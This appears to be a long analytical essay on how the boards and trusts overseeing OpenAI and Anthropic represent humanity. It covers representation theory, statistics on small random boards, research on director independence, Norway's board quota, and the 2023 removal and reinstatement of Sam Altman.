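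Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, argues that the contrast between delegates and trustees mixes up three questions: whether representatives aim at the good of everyone or of one part, whether they rely on their own judgement, and how much they respond to the threat of punishment. Burke aimed at the good of the whole nation and used his own judgement, but he still had to face voters. A mission-appointed director also uses their own judgement, but aims at the good of the whole world and never has to answer to the people affected.

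### Claiming to speak for humanity

Symbolic representation depends on acceptance. A monarch can stand for a country if its people see the monarch that way. Few people could name a director of either company, so most have had little chance to accept or reject the directors as symbols of humanity.

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) describes representation as a claim to represent a group, which an audience accepts or rejects. In this view, an election does not settle who represents whom, and unelected people often make such claims. Each claim includes a picture of the group, which may differ from the actual people. When OpenAI describes its board as serving humanity, it pictures a humanity that wants AGI and stands to gain from it, but many of the actual 8.3 billion people may not want AGI at all. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, made a related criticism in Thorbecke's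 December 2023 CNN analysis, *OpenAI’s technology is upending our everyday lives*. She thought the phrase "benefits all of humanity" suggested an oversimplified idea of what humanity wants.

Saward warns that a claim to represent people can silence them. If a board is thought to speak for humanity, giving a government or trade union a say may seem unnecessary. But the claim also gives people grounds to object. Altman's return left OpenAI with a board of three men. Adamczyk and Abrams (2023) report in *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI. Where are the women?* that the investor Ashley Mayer contrasted these "three white men" with the board's task of benefiting all of humanity. Two members of Congress wrote to urge a more diverse board, and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, promised one. The next three people to join for the first time were all women. The criticism may well have contributed to that,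 although OpenAI had already said that the three-man board was temporary.

In later work, Saward proposed three tests for people who claim to represent others: whether institutions connect them to the task, whether the people concerned accept the claim or could accept it, and whether they look independent of other interests. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors both pass the first test, because legal documents define their job. The trustees look more independent, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

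Both bodies do badly on acceptance. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees and investors had enough power to reject the board's claim to represent humanity, and did so. The Economist called them a "tiny part of humanity" that clearly felt misrepresented. Nobody else had a comparable way to reject or support the board.

### What can eleven seats mirror?

The current directors and trustees do not resemble humanity, but some of the mismatch would remain no matter how the companies chose them, because a small group cannot mirror a very large one. To see how much would remain, suppose the OpenAI Foundation filled its eleven seats by drawing names at random from everyone alive.

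INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute that uses United Nations data, gives the world's population as 8.30 billion. Of these people, 1.58 billion, or 19.1%, live in Africa. Each draw therefore has an 80.9% chance of picking someone from outside Africa, and the chance that all eleven do is 0.809¹¹, or 9.7%. The next table shows the same calculation for each region.

| Region | Share of world population | Average seats out of 11 | Chance of no seat |
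| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | 58.6% | 6.4 | Less than 0.01% |
| Africa | 19.1% | 2.1 | 9.7% |
| Europe | 9.0% | 1.0 | 36% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8.1% | 0.9 | 40% |
| Northern America | 4.7% | 0.5 | 59% |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 0.1 | 94% |

If board members were chosen at random from the world's population, only about one board in eight would include somebody from each of the five largest regions. A group would have to make up about 24% of the population to have a 95% chance of at least one seat, and Asia is the only region that large.

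Women make up about half of humanity, so a board of eleven people drawn at random from the world's population would have a 3.3% chance of including two women or fewer (the same as getting two heads or fewer in eleven coin tosses, which happens in 67 of 2,048 possible sequences). The Foundation has two women. Ten of its directors also made their careers mainly in the United States, and the chance of drawing ten or more people from all of Northern America is less than one in a trillion. The small number of seats cannot explain this board. It could explain the three-man board of late 2023, because a random board of three would have no women one time in eight.

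Pollsters use samples much larger than a board. The number of people needed to estimate a group's share of a population is roughly 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e², where p is the group's true share, e is the acceptable error and 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%. For an error of five percentage points, that is 385 people if the group makes up half the population and 238 if its share is the size of Africa's. With eleven people, the error for an evenly split population is about 30 points. If a randomly chosen board of eleven had five women, you could conclude only that women make up between about a sixth and three-quarters of humanity.

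Choosing members deliberately can make a small board more representative than choosing them at random. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, contrasts "microcosmic" representation, in which an assembly is a random sample of the public, with "selective" representation, in which the rules give certain groups more seats than they would otherwise win. An eleven-seat board could match humanity quite well by region and sex if it had six members from Asia, two from Africa and one each from Europe, Latin America and Northern America, and if five or six of the eleven were women. It could not also match income, religion, age and occupation, because five regions, two sexes and three income levels already make 30 combinations, far more than eleven members can cover.

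Each seat would also stand for about 755 million people. Mansbridge calls the main danger essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential identity. A banker from Tokyo and a farmer from Bangladesh are both Asian, but neither could obviously speak for the other. Mansbridge also counts shared experience as a form of resemblance. Adebayo Ogunlesi, the Lagos-born financier on the OpenAI Foundation's board, resembles most Nigerians in origin but not in working life.

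How much these gaps matter depends on what the board is doing. Mansbridge argues that when an assembly votes to settle a conflict of interests, each side should have votes in proportion to its numbers. When members are trying to understand a problem, one person with the relevant perspective may be enough. Left-handed people, for instance, should have a voice in decisions about the design of surgical instruments. Much of a board's work is understanding problems, so eleven well-chosen people could cover more of the relevant perspectives than their number suggests.

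Mansbridge thinks that in practice a disadvantaged group often needs several seats. A lone member may hesitate to speak or fail to convince the others, and cannot sit on every committee or express the disagreements within the group. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to track the harms of AI, said in Thorbecke's analysis that a seat without decision-making power is "window dressing".

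John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argue that bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which cannot include everyone they affect, can instead represent discourses, meaning shared sets of assumptions and judgements about an issue. The main outlooks on AI may be few enough for each to have a seat on a small board. Some people want faster progress, some want a halt, and others worry more about jobs or concentrated power. Somebody would still have to decide which outlooks deserve a seat, and existing directors may not want to appoint their critics.

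### When does resemblance help?

Mansbridge answers the question in her title with a "contingent yes". She argues that representatives who resemble the people they represent improve decisions in two situations: when distrust hinders communication between a group and the people in power, and when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that people have not yet fully worked out or expressed what they want. Apart from improving decisions, resemblance can counter an old belief that a group is unfit to govern and make an institution more legitimate in the eyes of people who have suffered discrimination. Mansbridge (2023) later wrote that the effort put into descriptive representation should vary with the need.

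By that standard, AI companies have a fairly strong need for directors who share the experience of the people AI affects. Many people have not yet worked out what their interests in AI are. A call-centre worker in Manila may not know whether next year's models will help her or replace her, so a director could not find out what she wants just by asking her. A director who had done similar work would be more likely to see the problem before she complained.

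Resembling a group does not guarantee that a representative will act for it. In the 1970s New Hampshire had a higher share of women in its legislature than any other state, yet the political scientist Irene Diamond found that most of the female legislators did not see themselves as acting for women. Mansbridge also mentions the risk that people may stop checking what representatives do because those representatives look like them.

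### Can competent directors serve people they do not resemble?

Directors may not need to resemble humanity as long as they serve its interests well. Few patients would prefer a less skilled surgeon with a background like their own. When news reports in 2023 suggested that OpenAI might add women to its board, Elon Musk replied that what mattered was having directors who "deeply understand AI and will stand up to Sam". Pitkin also thought that people should choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look like. Mansbridge agrees that serving people's interests comes first, and warns in *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015) that attention to legislators' backgrounds can distract from their ability and desire to promote effective policies.

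The case for competence is convincing for interests that nearly everyone shares. For example, directors don't need a world survey to know that people do not want AI to help a terrorist make a biological weapon. They do need to judge whether the safeguards work, and their nationality has little to do with that. But this argument sets a demanding standard for the present boards, which have no AI researchers among their outside voting directors.

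Competence helps less when people want different things. Political theorists have no agreed definition of interests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some define them by what people want, and others by what is good for people whether they want it or not. Suppose a new model can do most call-centre work at a tenth of the cost. Customers would gain, but workers would lose their jobs. An economist can estimate the size of both effects, but expertise can't settle how much cheaper service makes up for a lost job, or whether the company should wait a year so that workers can retrain.

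People who know the technology well also disagree. In 2026 Altman criticised people so worried about AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Both men lead companies that promise to benefit humanity. If they disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety, understanding AI better will not settle the disagreement.

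The New Atlantis essay likewise argues that the public has to agree on what it wants from AI before anyone can align AI with human desires. It describes an imaginary summit at which Thomas Newcomen, who installed the first successful atmospheric steam engine in 1712, asks monarchs and peasants how the world should use the engine. Nobody there could have foreseen the Industrial Revolution, so even a perfectly representative meeting would have had little basis for deciding. But a meeting of engineers probably wouldn't have foreseen it either.

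Even when interests are clear, someone has to check that directors are serving them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call the people who guard the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic "agents without principals". A principal is the person an agent acts for, who can normally instruct or replace the agent. Fried and Reiter argue that benefiting society is too open-ended a goal for a company to design incentives for directors to pursue it. This weakens the comparison with surgeons. A hospital can compare a surgeon's results with those of others, and a medical regulator can end a surgeon's career, but directors largely judge for themselves whether they have served humanity well.

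Fried and Reiter also say these directors answer only to themselves. That overstates the law, since others can enforce the Foundation's duties and the terms of the Trust, but they use "accountability" to mean investors' power to replace the directors. Giving investors that power would make the directors answer to the group whose influence the mission bodies exist to limit, and humanity would still have no way to replace them.

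Competent directors can therefore be good guardians of interests that most people share. To be representatives in Pitkin's sense, they would also have to respond to the people they act for. Wendy Salkin, a philosopher who studies unelected spokespeople, argues that such spokespeople should consult the group they speak for, be open about what they do, welcome criticism and tolerate dissent. A board could do all of this without changing how it chooses its members. The people it acts for would still not have authorised it, but their wishes might affect what it did.

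### People who are not yet born

Anthropic's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, which presumably includes people who do not exist yet. These future people cannot choose directors, remove them or complain about them, and no procedure could give them a say, though a better one could give living people more of one. The officials who can enforce the OpenAI Foundation's duties answer only to present-day voters.

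Saward notes that some theorists, including Robyn Eckersley, Andrew Dobson and Robert Goodin, have tried to extend representation to future generations through stewardship or "virtual representation". A virtual representative acts for people who have no vote, on the assumption that he or she shares or understands their interests. This is close to guardianship, and it is a weak substitute for representation when the people concerned are alive and able to speak, but future people cannot have anything stronger.

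A board could try to resemble future people, since demographers know something about where they will be born. INED's table gives 30 births a year per 1,000 people in Africa and 16 per 1,000 worldwide. Africa has 19% of the world's people, so it has about 36% of the births. If the random draw reflected births instead of the whole population, the chance of a board with no African member would fall from 9.7% to 0.8%. A board that mirrored today's population would already be a poor match for the people who will live with AI the longest. By 2050, one person in four will be African, according to a UN projection reported in GZERO Media's *Africa's fountain of youth*.

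Claims to speak for future people are unusually hard to challenge because future people, unlike living people, cannot reply, in Saward's words, "who are you to tell me what I want?" There could also be so many of them that a director could claim their interests outweigh almost any interest of people alive today. Appeals to future people can also support opposite decisions. One director might want to move faster because AI could cure diseases for every later generation, while another might want to slow down because human extinction would prevent later generations from existing. Major decisions about AI will also affect who is born, so there is no fixed group whose wishes directors could try to guess.

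The political philosopher Brian Barry wrote that a policy is in someone's interest if it increases their opportunities to get what they want, "whatever that may be". Directors can apply this test without knowing what people will want in 2150. It gives them a strong reason to avoid irreversible steps, such as helping a small group take permanent control of a country, and less reason to worry about mistakes that later generations could correct. But delay can also do permanent harm, because some people who are ill now will die before AI helps to find a treatment. Directors cannot use Barry's definition to weigh those patients against people not yet born.

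## Does it matter that directors come from a few professional circles?

Critics have made opposite complaints about OpenAI's directors. In 2023 they said the outside directors knew too little about business and were too close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members regard a future AI catastrophe as one of the world's most urgent problems. Critics later said the replacement directors came too heavily from technology companies and finance.

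### Too far from business, or too close to it?

VentureBeat noted that soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, journalists focused on reported ties between effective altruism and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also argued that a title like Toner's, director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre, could give "a false sense of understanding" of how entrepreneurs innovate.

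Khosla had money at stake, and Toner rejected this view of the directors' motives. She said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a desire to slow OpenAI's work. But Khosla's point about business experience does not depend on the directors' motives, because people who have never run a large company may misjudge how its employees and investors will react.

The new board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers met the opposite criticism within days. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) quotes Greg Lau, who advises companies on their boards, as saying that Taylor and Summers would "bring a sense of order" but that OpenAI needed directors who really understood AI. Patricia Lenkov, an executive recruiter, wanted people from other parts of the world. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out that the board still had no women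 "but at least now there's a Big Tech company". Microsoft had gained a seat as a non-voting observer.

OpenAI has since added both AI researchers and financiers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) described the heads of Nubank and BNY, who joined in July 2026, as "Wall Street ballast" for a company preparing to face public investors. Dina meant this more as a description than a criticism, but a director who is good at reassuring investors is not necessarily good at resisting them.

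After Altman's return, Tom Chavez proposed in The Information that OpenAI have a board made up of a data ethicist, a philosopher of mind, a neuroscientist, a computer scientist and a political strategist. OpenAI has since appointed two computer scientists, but nobody whose career was in the other four fields. Chavez blamed the crisis on a board that was out of line with management and investors, and he was not asking for a more independent one. Directors from different fields could still all agree with the chief executive.

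### How a narrow circle can lead to worse decisions

Boards often draw from a narrow circle because the people choosing new directors tend to think first of people they know or people their friends recommend. Shareholders at an ordinary company can reject the candidates, although they nearly always elect them. The OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so people from the same circle can fill the seats for years without any outsider having to approve them.

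Directors may also feel loyal to a chief executive who helped them get their seat or whom they have grown to like. Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert, said that directors should push the chief executive for answers but that "by human nature" this gets harder the longer they serve.

Even directors who are loyal only to the mission can share mistaken assumptions. A board of AI safety researchers might think hard about human extinction and give little attention to bias or misinformation, a common criticism of effective altruists. A board of company founders might assume that a successful product should reach as many people as possible. In either case, honest and careful directors could still miss the problem because none of them would think to raise it.

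Lenkov warned that OpenAI's three-man board risked such groupthink. But she also said the directors must "communicate their unequivocal support for Sam Altman" so that employees could get back to work. Her advice makes sense for a company that had almost lost its staff, but following it would have made it harder for the directors to question Altman a month later.

The last problem is conflicts of interest. In a small field, the same people work for AI companies, for the institutes that study them and for the governments that regulate them. A director with a second role may have to recuse themselves, which means staying out of a decision, or resign. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has lost three of its nine trustees in this way:

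- Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research institute he runs, according to a note from Anthropic quoted in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.
- Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee since January 2026, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

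Cuéllar's move is the most worrying kind, because he went from overseeing the company to working for its managers. A trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason not to upset the people who could offer one. There is no public evidence that this affected what Cuéllar did as a trustee. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce the temptation, but it might put off some good candidates.

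### Paul Christiano's career

Christiano has moved from OpenAI to Anthropic's Trust, the US government and the OpenAI Foundation's board, and his career shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of a small expert circle. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic's board later chose him as a trustee after what Anthropic described as a year-long search. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then named him head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

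Before Christiano's government appointment was official, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the new institute, had threatened to resign. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and to the related view that the long-term future should have priority would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, so it is hard to know how many people objected. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's main tasks, including work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

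Christiano used to work at OpenAI, but his account of why he joined its board suggests he will not be lenient with the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and said these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He added that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

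He shares some assumptions with the people he oversees. He thinks that AI could soon take over AI research and that this could lead quickly to superintelligence, and he cites OpenAI's forecasts and a post by its chief scientist in support. His statement is almost entirely about loss of control and does not cover lost jobs or a government using AI against its own citizens. His appointment gave the board someone more worried about a danger that OpenAI's leaders already discuss, but it did less to widen the range of dangers it considers.

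Christiano's new role gives OpenAI an expert overseer, but it also takes him away from the government work he knew best. At the AI Safety Institute and its successor, he had worked on evaluating advanced models, including abilities that matter for national security, and he now has to stay out of all such evaluations there.

### Friends and appointees of the chief executive

Stock exchanges usually count a director as independent if they have no financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, added social ties to this test. They studied the 100 largest American companies on Fortune's list from 1996 to 2005, and recorded whether each director shared a university, military service, home region, academic subject or industry with the chief executive. They generally classed a director with two such ties as socially dependent. The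 share of boards with an independent majority was 87% by the usual definition, but only 62% when social ties were included. At the healthcare company Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of 13 directors were independent by the usual test, but only five had neither kind of tie.

Chief executives with social ties to their directors tended to be paid more. Average pay was $12.8 million a year, but chief executives earned $3.3 million less when most directors were independent in the usual sense and also had no social ties to them. Independence in the usual sense alone made no significant difference to pay. Boards with social ties to the chief executive were also less likely to replace them after poor results.

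These ties do not always decide how a director votes. D'Angelo and Altman both studied computer science and ran technology companies, so D'Angelo would probably have counted as dependent under Hwang and Kim's test. He still voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because companies do not choose directors at random. A complicated business might need both an expensive chief executive and directors who know the industry. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, addressed this by studying what happened when directors died or retired, which usually has little to do with how the company is doing. Their data covered 2,083 large American companies from 2000 to 2007, and they counted shared employers, schools, clubs and charities as ties between a director and the chief executive. Company value rose more after the death or retirement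 of a director with such ties than after the loss of a director without them.

They also found that companies with many such ties bought other companies more often, and that their takeover bids destroyed an average of $473 million of shareholder value, $354 million more than other companies' bids. The damage was greatest where shareholders had weak rights. OpenAI and Anthropic have limited shareholders' power over the board to protect the mission, so if directors become too friendly with the chief executive, outside investors will have few ways to correct them.

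A director does not need to be an old friend of the chief executive to be reluctant to challenge them. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used a simpler measure, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office:

co-option = directors who joined under the current chief executive ÷ all directors

In one study of large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47% of directors had joined the board after the chief executive took office, a measure called co-option. Boards normally become more likely to force out a chief executive as the company's performance gets worse. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option, a typical difference between companies, weakened that link by about two-thirds. Pay and capital spending were also higher at companies with more co-opted boards. The same pattern held for directors who were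 formally independent but had joined under the chief executive. Closer supervision was associated with independent directors who had been there before the chief executive.

Coles and colleagues had to guess which departures were forced, so they counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out. They had a better way to check whether co-option itself was responsible, using rules American stock exchanges adopted in 2002 that required most directors to be independent. Companies that fell short generally appointed new directors, who all joined under the existing chief executive, so a rule meant to strengthen boards also made them more co-opted. The results in these companies were broadly similar.

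By this measure the OpenAI Foundation's board scores 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, because everyone except Altman and D'Angelo joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. But Altman did not choose all nine. He had no seat when the board selected Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman, and he has had only one vote since. Anthropic's board scores at least 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, mostly because Dario Amodei has led the company since its founding. The Trust appointed three of those four directors. Having a separate body appoint directors should make those who join under a chief executive less likely to feel loyal to that executive, as long as the executives do not choose the candidates.

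Lee (2012), in *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value*, found that ties between directors and the chief executive were associated with fewer takeovers at American companies from 2000 to 2010, the opposite of Fracassi and Tate's result. The two studies measured ties differently, and Lee's is a working paper. Fracassi and Tate's result is more convincing because it uses deaths and retirements, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

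There may also be benefits. *The bright side of co-opted boards* reports that companies with more co-opted directors innovate more, as measured by patents and citations. The paper suggests this is because chief executives take more risks when they are less afraid of losing their jobs. That is good for most companies, but it could be a problem at an AI company, where directors are there partly to stop the chief executive from taking risks with other people's safety.

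The main difficulty in applying these studies to a mission is that they measure pay, dismissals, investment and share prices, and a chief executive could do well on all four while neglecting the mission. Directors' loyalty could even help the mission if the chief executive cared more about safety than the investors did and needed the board's support for a costly delay. The finding most likely to apply is that friends and appointees are less willing to confront the chief executive. Refusing to release a profitable model requires at least as much willingness to confront them as cutting their bonus does.

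### What happened when Norway widened the circle

Norway's quota for women on boards was close to an experiment in making companies look beyond their usual candidates. The country's trade minister, Ansgar Gabrielsen, surprised investors by supporting a quota on 22 February 2002, in an interview headlined "Sick and tired of the old men's club!" Women then held 9% of board seats. The eventual law required about 40% on most large boards, and companies that did not comply faced forced liquidation.

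In *The Changing of the Boards* (2012), Ahern and Dittmar concluded that the quota had caused a significant fall in share prices and a large decline in company value over the following years. An early version of their study covered 130 listed companies, according to the University of Michigan's *Women on board*. Shares fell by 2.6% on average in the three days after the announcement, and by 5% at companies with no women on the board. They explained the declines by saying that the quota had led to younger and less experienced boards.

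That conclusion has not held up well. *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022) notes that Gabrielsen publicly withdrew his support the next day, Saturday 23 February. Ahern and Dittmar's final study measured share prices over five days and did not account for the withdrawal. Eckbo and colleagues used the same method but separated the two events, and found that prices fell after the withdrawal, which had made a quota less likely. If investors were reacting to the quota at all, they seem to have wanted it.

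Even that may read too much into the figures. Share prices in one country tend to rise and fall together, so 100 companies do not provide 100 independent pieces of evidence. Once Eckbo and colleagues allowed for this, neither piece of news had a statistically significant effect. They also tracked companies until April 2008, when all had complied, and found no significant difference in returns between those that had started with all-male boards and the others.

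The long-term decline was about 20% in Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. Ahern and Dittmar used each board's share of women before the quota to estimate how much the law had forced it to change. But larger companies already had more women on their boards, and size also affects Tobin's Q. The supposed effect appeared only when the financial crisis began, and it was no longer statistically significant when Eckbo and colleagues left out five large state-controlled companies, which had found it easier to raise money during the crisis.

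So Norway's companies did not run out of good candidates. Eckbo and colleagues cite research by Marianne Bertrand and others, which found that the women who joined under the quota were better educated and had more professional experience than the women who had served before it. The companies also did not earn the higher profits that supporters of the quota had expected. Thorburn told Science Norway that they "did neither better nor worse" after their boards changed.

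Norway's law is better evidence about the drawbacks of recruiting directors more widely than about the benefits. It required more women on boards but not people from other professions, so a woman from finance could replace a man from finance. The studies also could not detect improvements that don't affect the share price, such as a director noticing that a product harms people the rest of the board had not considered.

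### Does overseeing AI require insiders?

The best argument for choosing directors from a narrow circle is that few people know enough to oversee the most advanced AI. Someone has to recognise when a safety test is too easy, or when a model might be behaving well only because it detects that it is being tested. Most people who can do this have worked for an AI company or with people who have. A board that excluded everyone with that background would have to rely on managers to explain test results, including results that made those managers look bad.

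Personal ties can also help directors get information. Fracassi and Tate discuss the theory that chief executives tell friendly directors more because it is risky to confide in a director who might dismiss them. They also cite studies in which personal networks helped venture capitalists and fund managers to invest better. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that closer ties between a chief executive and other top managers were associated with better results when it was hard for outsiders to learn about the company. An unreleased AI model is certainly hard for outsiders to learn about. But Kim and Lu's finding concerns ties among managers, who are supposed to work as a team, while directors also have to check that team's work.

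Kim and Lu also found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their top managers, both through appointments and through existing social ties. This did not happen where the chief executive gained more social ties to the independent directors instead. Changing the board alone may therefore not solve the problem. An AI company with a stricter board might end up with a management team more loyal to the chief executive, and the board would still depend on that team for its information.

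Rare knowledge is a good reason to appoint someone like Christiano despite his past at OpenAI, but it is not a reason to draw the rest of the board from a few professions. OpenAI and Anthropic need only a handful of directors who understand AI in depth, and they could find the others almost anywhere. Yet Christiano and Zico Kolter, the two AI researchers on the OpenAI Foundation's board, have no vote on the company's board, while the Foundation's three directors from finance all have one. A company preparing to sell shares needs someone who understands investors, but that knowledge is much easier to find than Christiano's.

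## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove Sam Altman in 2023?

OpenAI's board did remove Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, but by the following Tuesday the directors had agreed to take him back. They still had the legal power to refuse. No court had ruled against them, and OpenAI's investors had no right to replace them.

Most of the people involved have since testified about those days in Musk v. Altman, in which Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court was not asked to decide whether the directors were right to remove Altman. Some witnesses had reasons to favour one side. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman, said in 2025 that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and Shivon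 Zilis, a former director, has children with Musk.

### How the board came to act

After Reid Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd left in 2023 and were not replaced, the board had three insiders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Neither group could outvote the other on a new director.

Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an October 2025 deposition, he said removing Altman had not seemed feasible earlier. He had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he had after the three departures.

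In the autumn, Ilya Sutskever took his concerns to the board's independent directors, who asked for evidence. He wrote them a 52-page memo, based largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and sent it as a disappearing message. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

The outsiders may also have had a reason to hurry. In October Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If she had left and Sutskever had then sided with Altman, the insiders would have had three of the five remaining votes and could have picked the new directors themselves.

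On 16 November D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

### From dismissal to return

The directors told Altman he was being removed on a video call on Friday. He testified that they would say only that he had not been consistently candid, and that he warned them that announcing it in a blog post, as they planned, would cause chaos (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard only moments before the public did. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president in protest.

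By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that could house Altman's team, according to California Insider. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would not survive without Altman. The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever said in his deposition that he was very unhappy about the idea, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

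All weekend the directors also talked to Altman about coming back. D'Angelo looked for a set of directors that both sides could accept, but Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected the one he proposed. Murati was now working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late on Sunday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new AI research team.

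On Monday hundreds of employees threatened to join them, and more than 750 eventually signed their letter, according to Field. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman. Microsoft also announced that it was offering everyone at OpenAI a job (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

The deal of 21 November gave Altman his job back but not his seat on the board. He had insisted that the directors who dismissed him resign, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley did. In return, the departing directors secured an outside investigation. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman had proposed these three directors in a text to Nadella, with Taylor to handle the investigation. In a message OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers.

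### The directors' reasons and Altman's reply

Toner testified that no single act led to the dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candour, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Her best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she discovered from screenshots on Twitter. She said this did not surprise her because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the entire board expressed extreme concern about it. Zilis left before the vote on Altman, so she was not defending her own decision, but her ties to Musk make her less than neutral.

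The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley grouped the board's concerns into Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior staff. She had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors. But resisting that pressure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and by 2023 the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

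Some of the complaints were about safety procedures. *OpenAI #16* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft gave people in India access to an early ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety check, and that Altman briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. Another complaint had weaker evidence. In a memo, Sutskever accused Altman of wrongly claiming that GPT-4 Turbo did not need approval from the company's safety board. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had heard this only from Murati and did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model.

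Murati's testimony supports part of the memo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her saying that Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person". But she called her concerns "completely management related" and had wanted him to lead more clearly rather than leave.

ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Altman told the jury he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". One complaint was that the directors had not known he owned OpenAI's startup fund. He said he had owned it temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from it. Nadella testified that nobody on the board gave him a clear reason for the dismissal, and he guessed that jealousy or poor communication was the cause.

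The outside investigation partly supported each side. WilmerHale, a law firm, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents between December 2023 and March 2024. According to a summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had rushed, without a full inquiry or letting him respond. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

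WilmerHale's conclusion that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" seems to contradict the former directors' testimony that Altman misled them about safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous but no longer trusted what Altman told them about safety. This distinction matters little for a board whose job is to protect a mission, because directors who cannot rely on a chief executive's account of a safety review do not know whether the product is safe.

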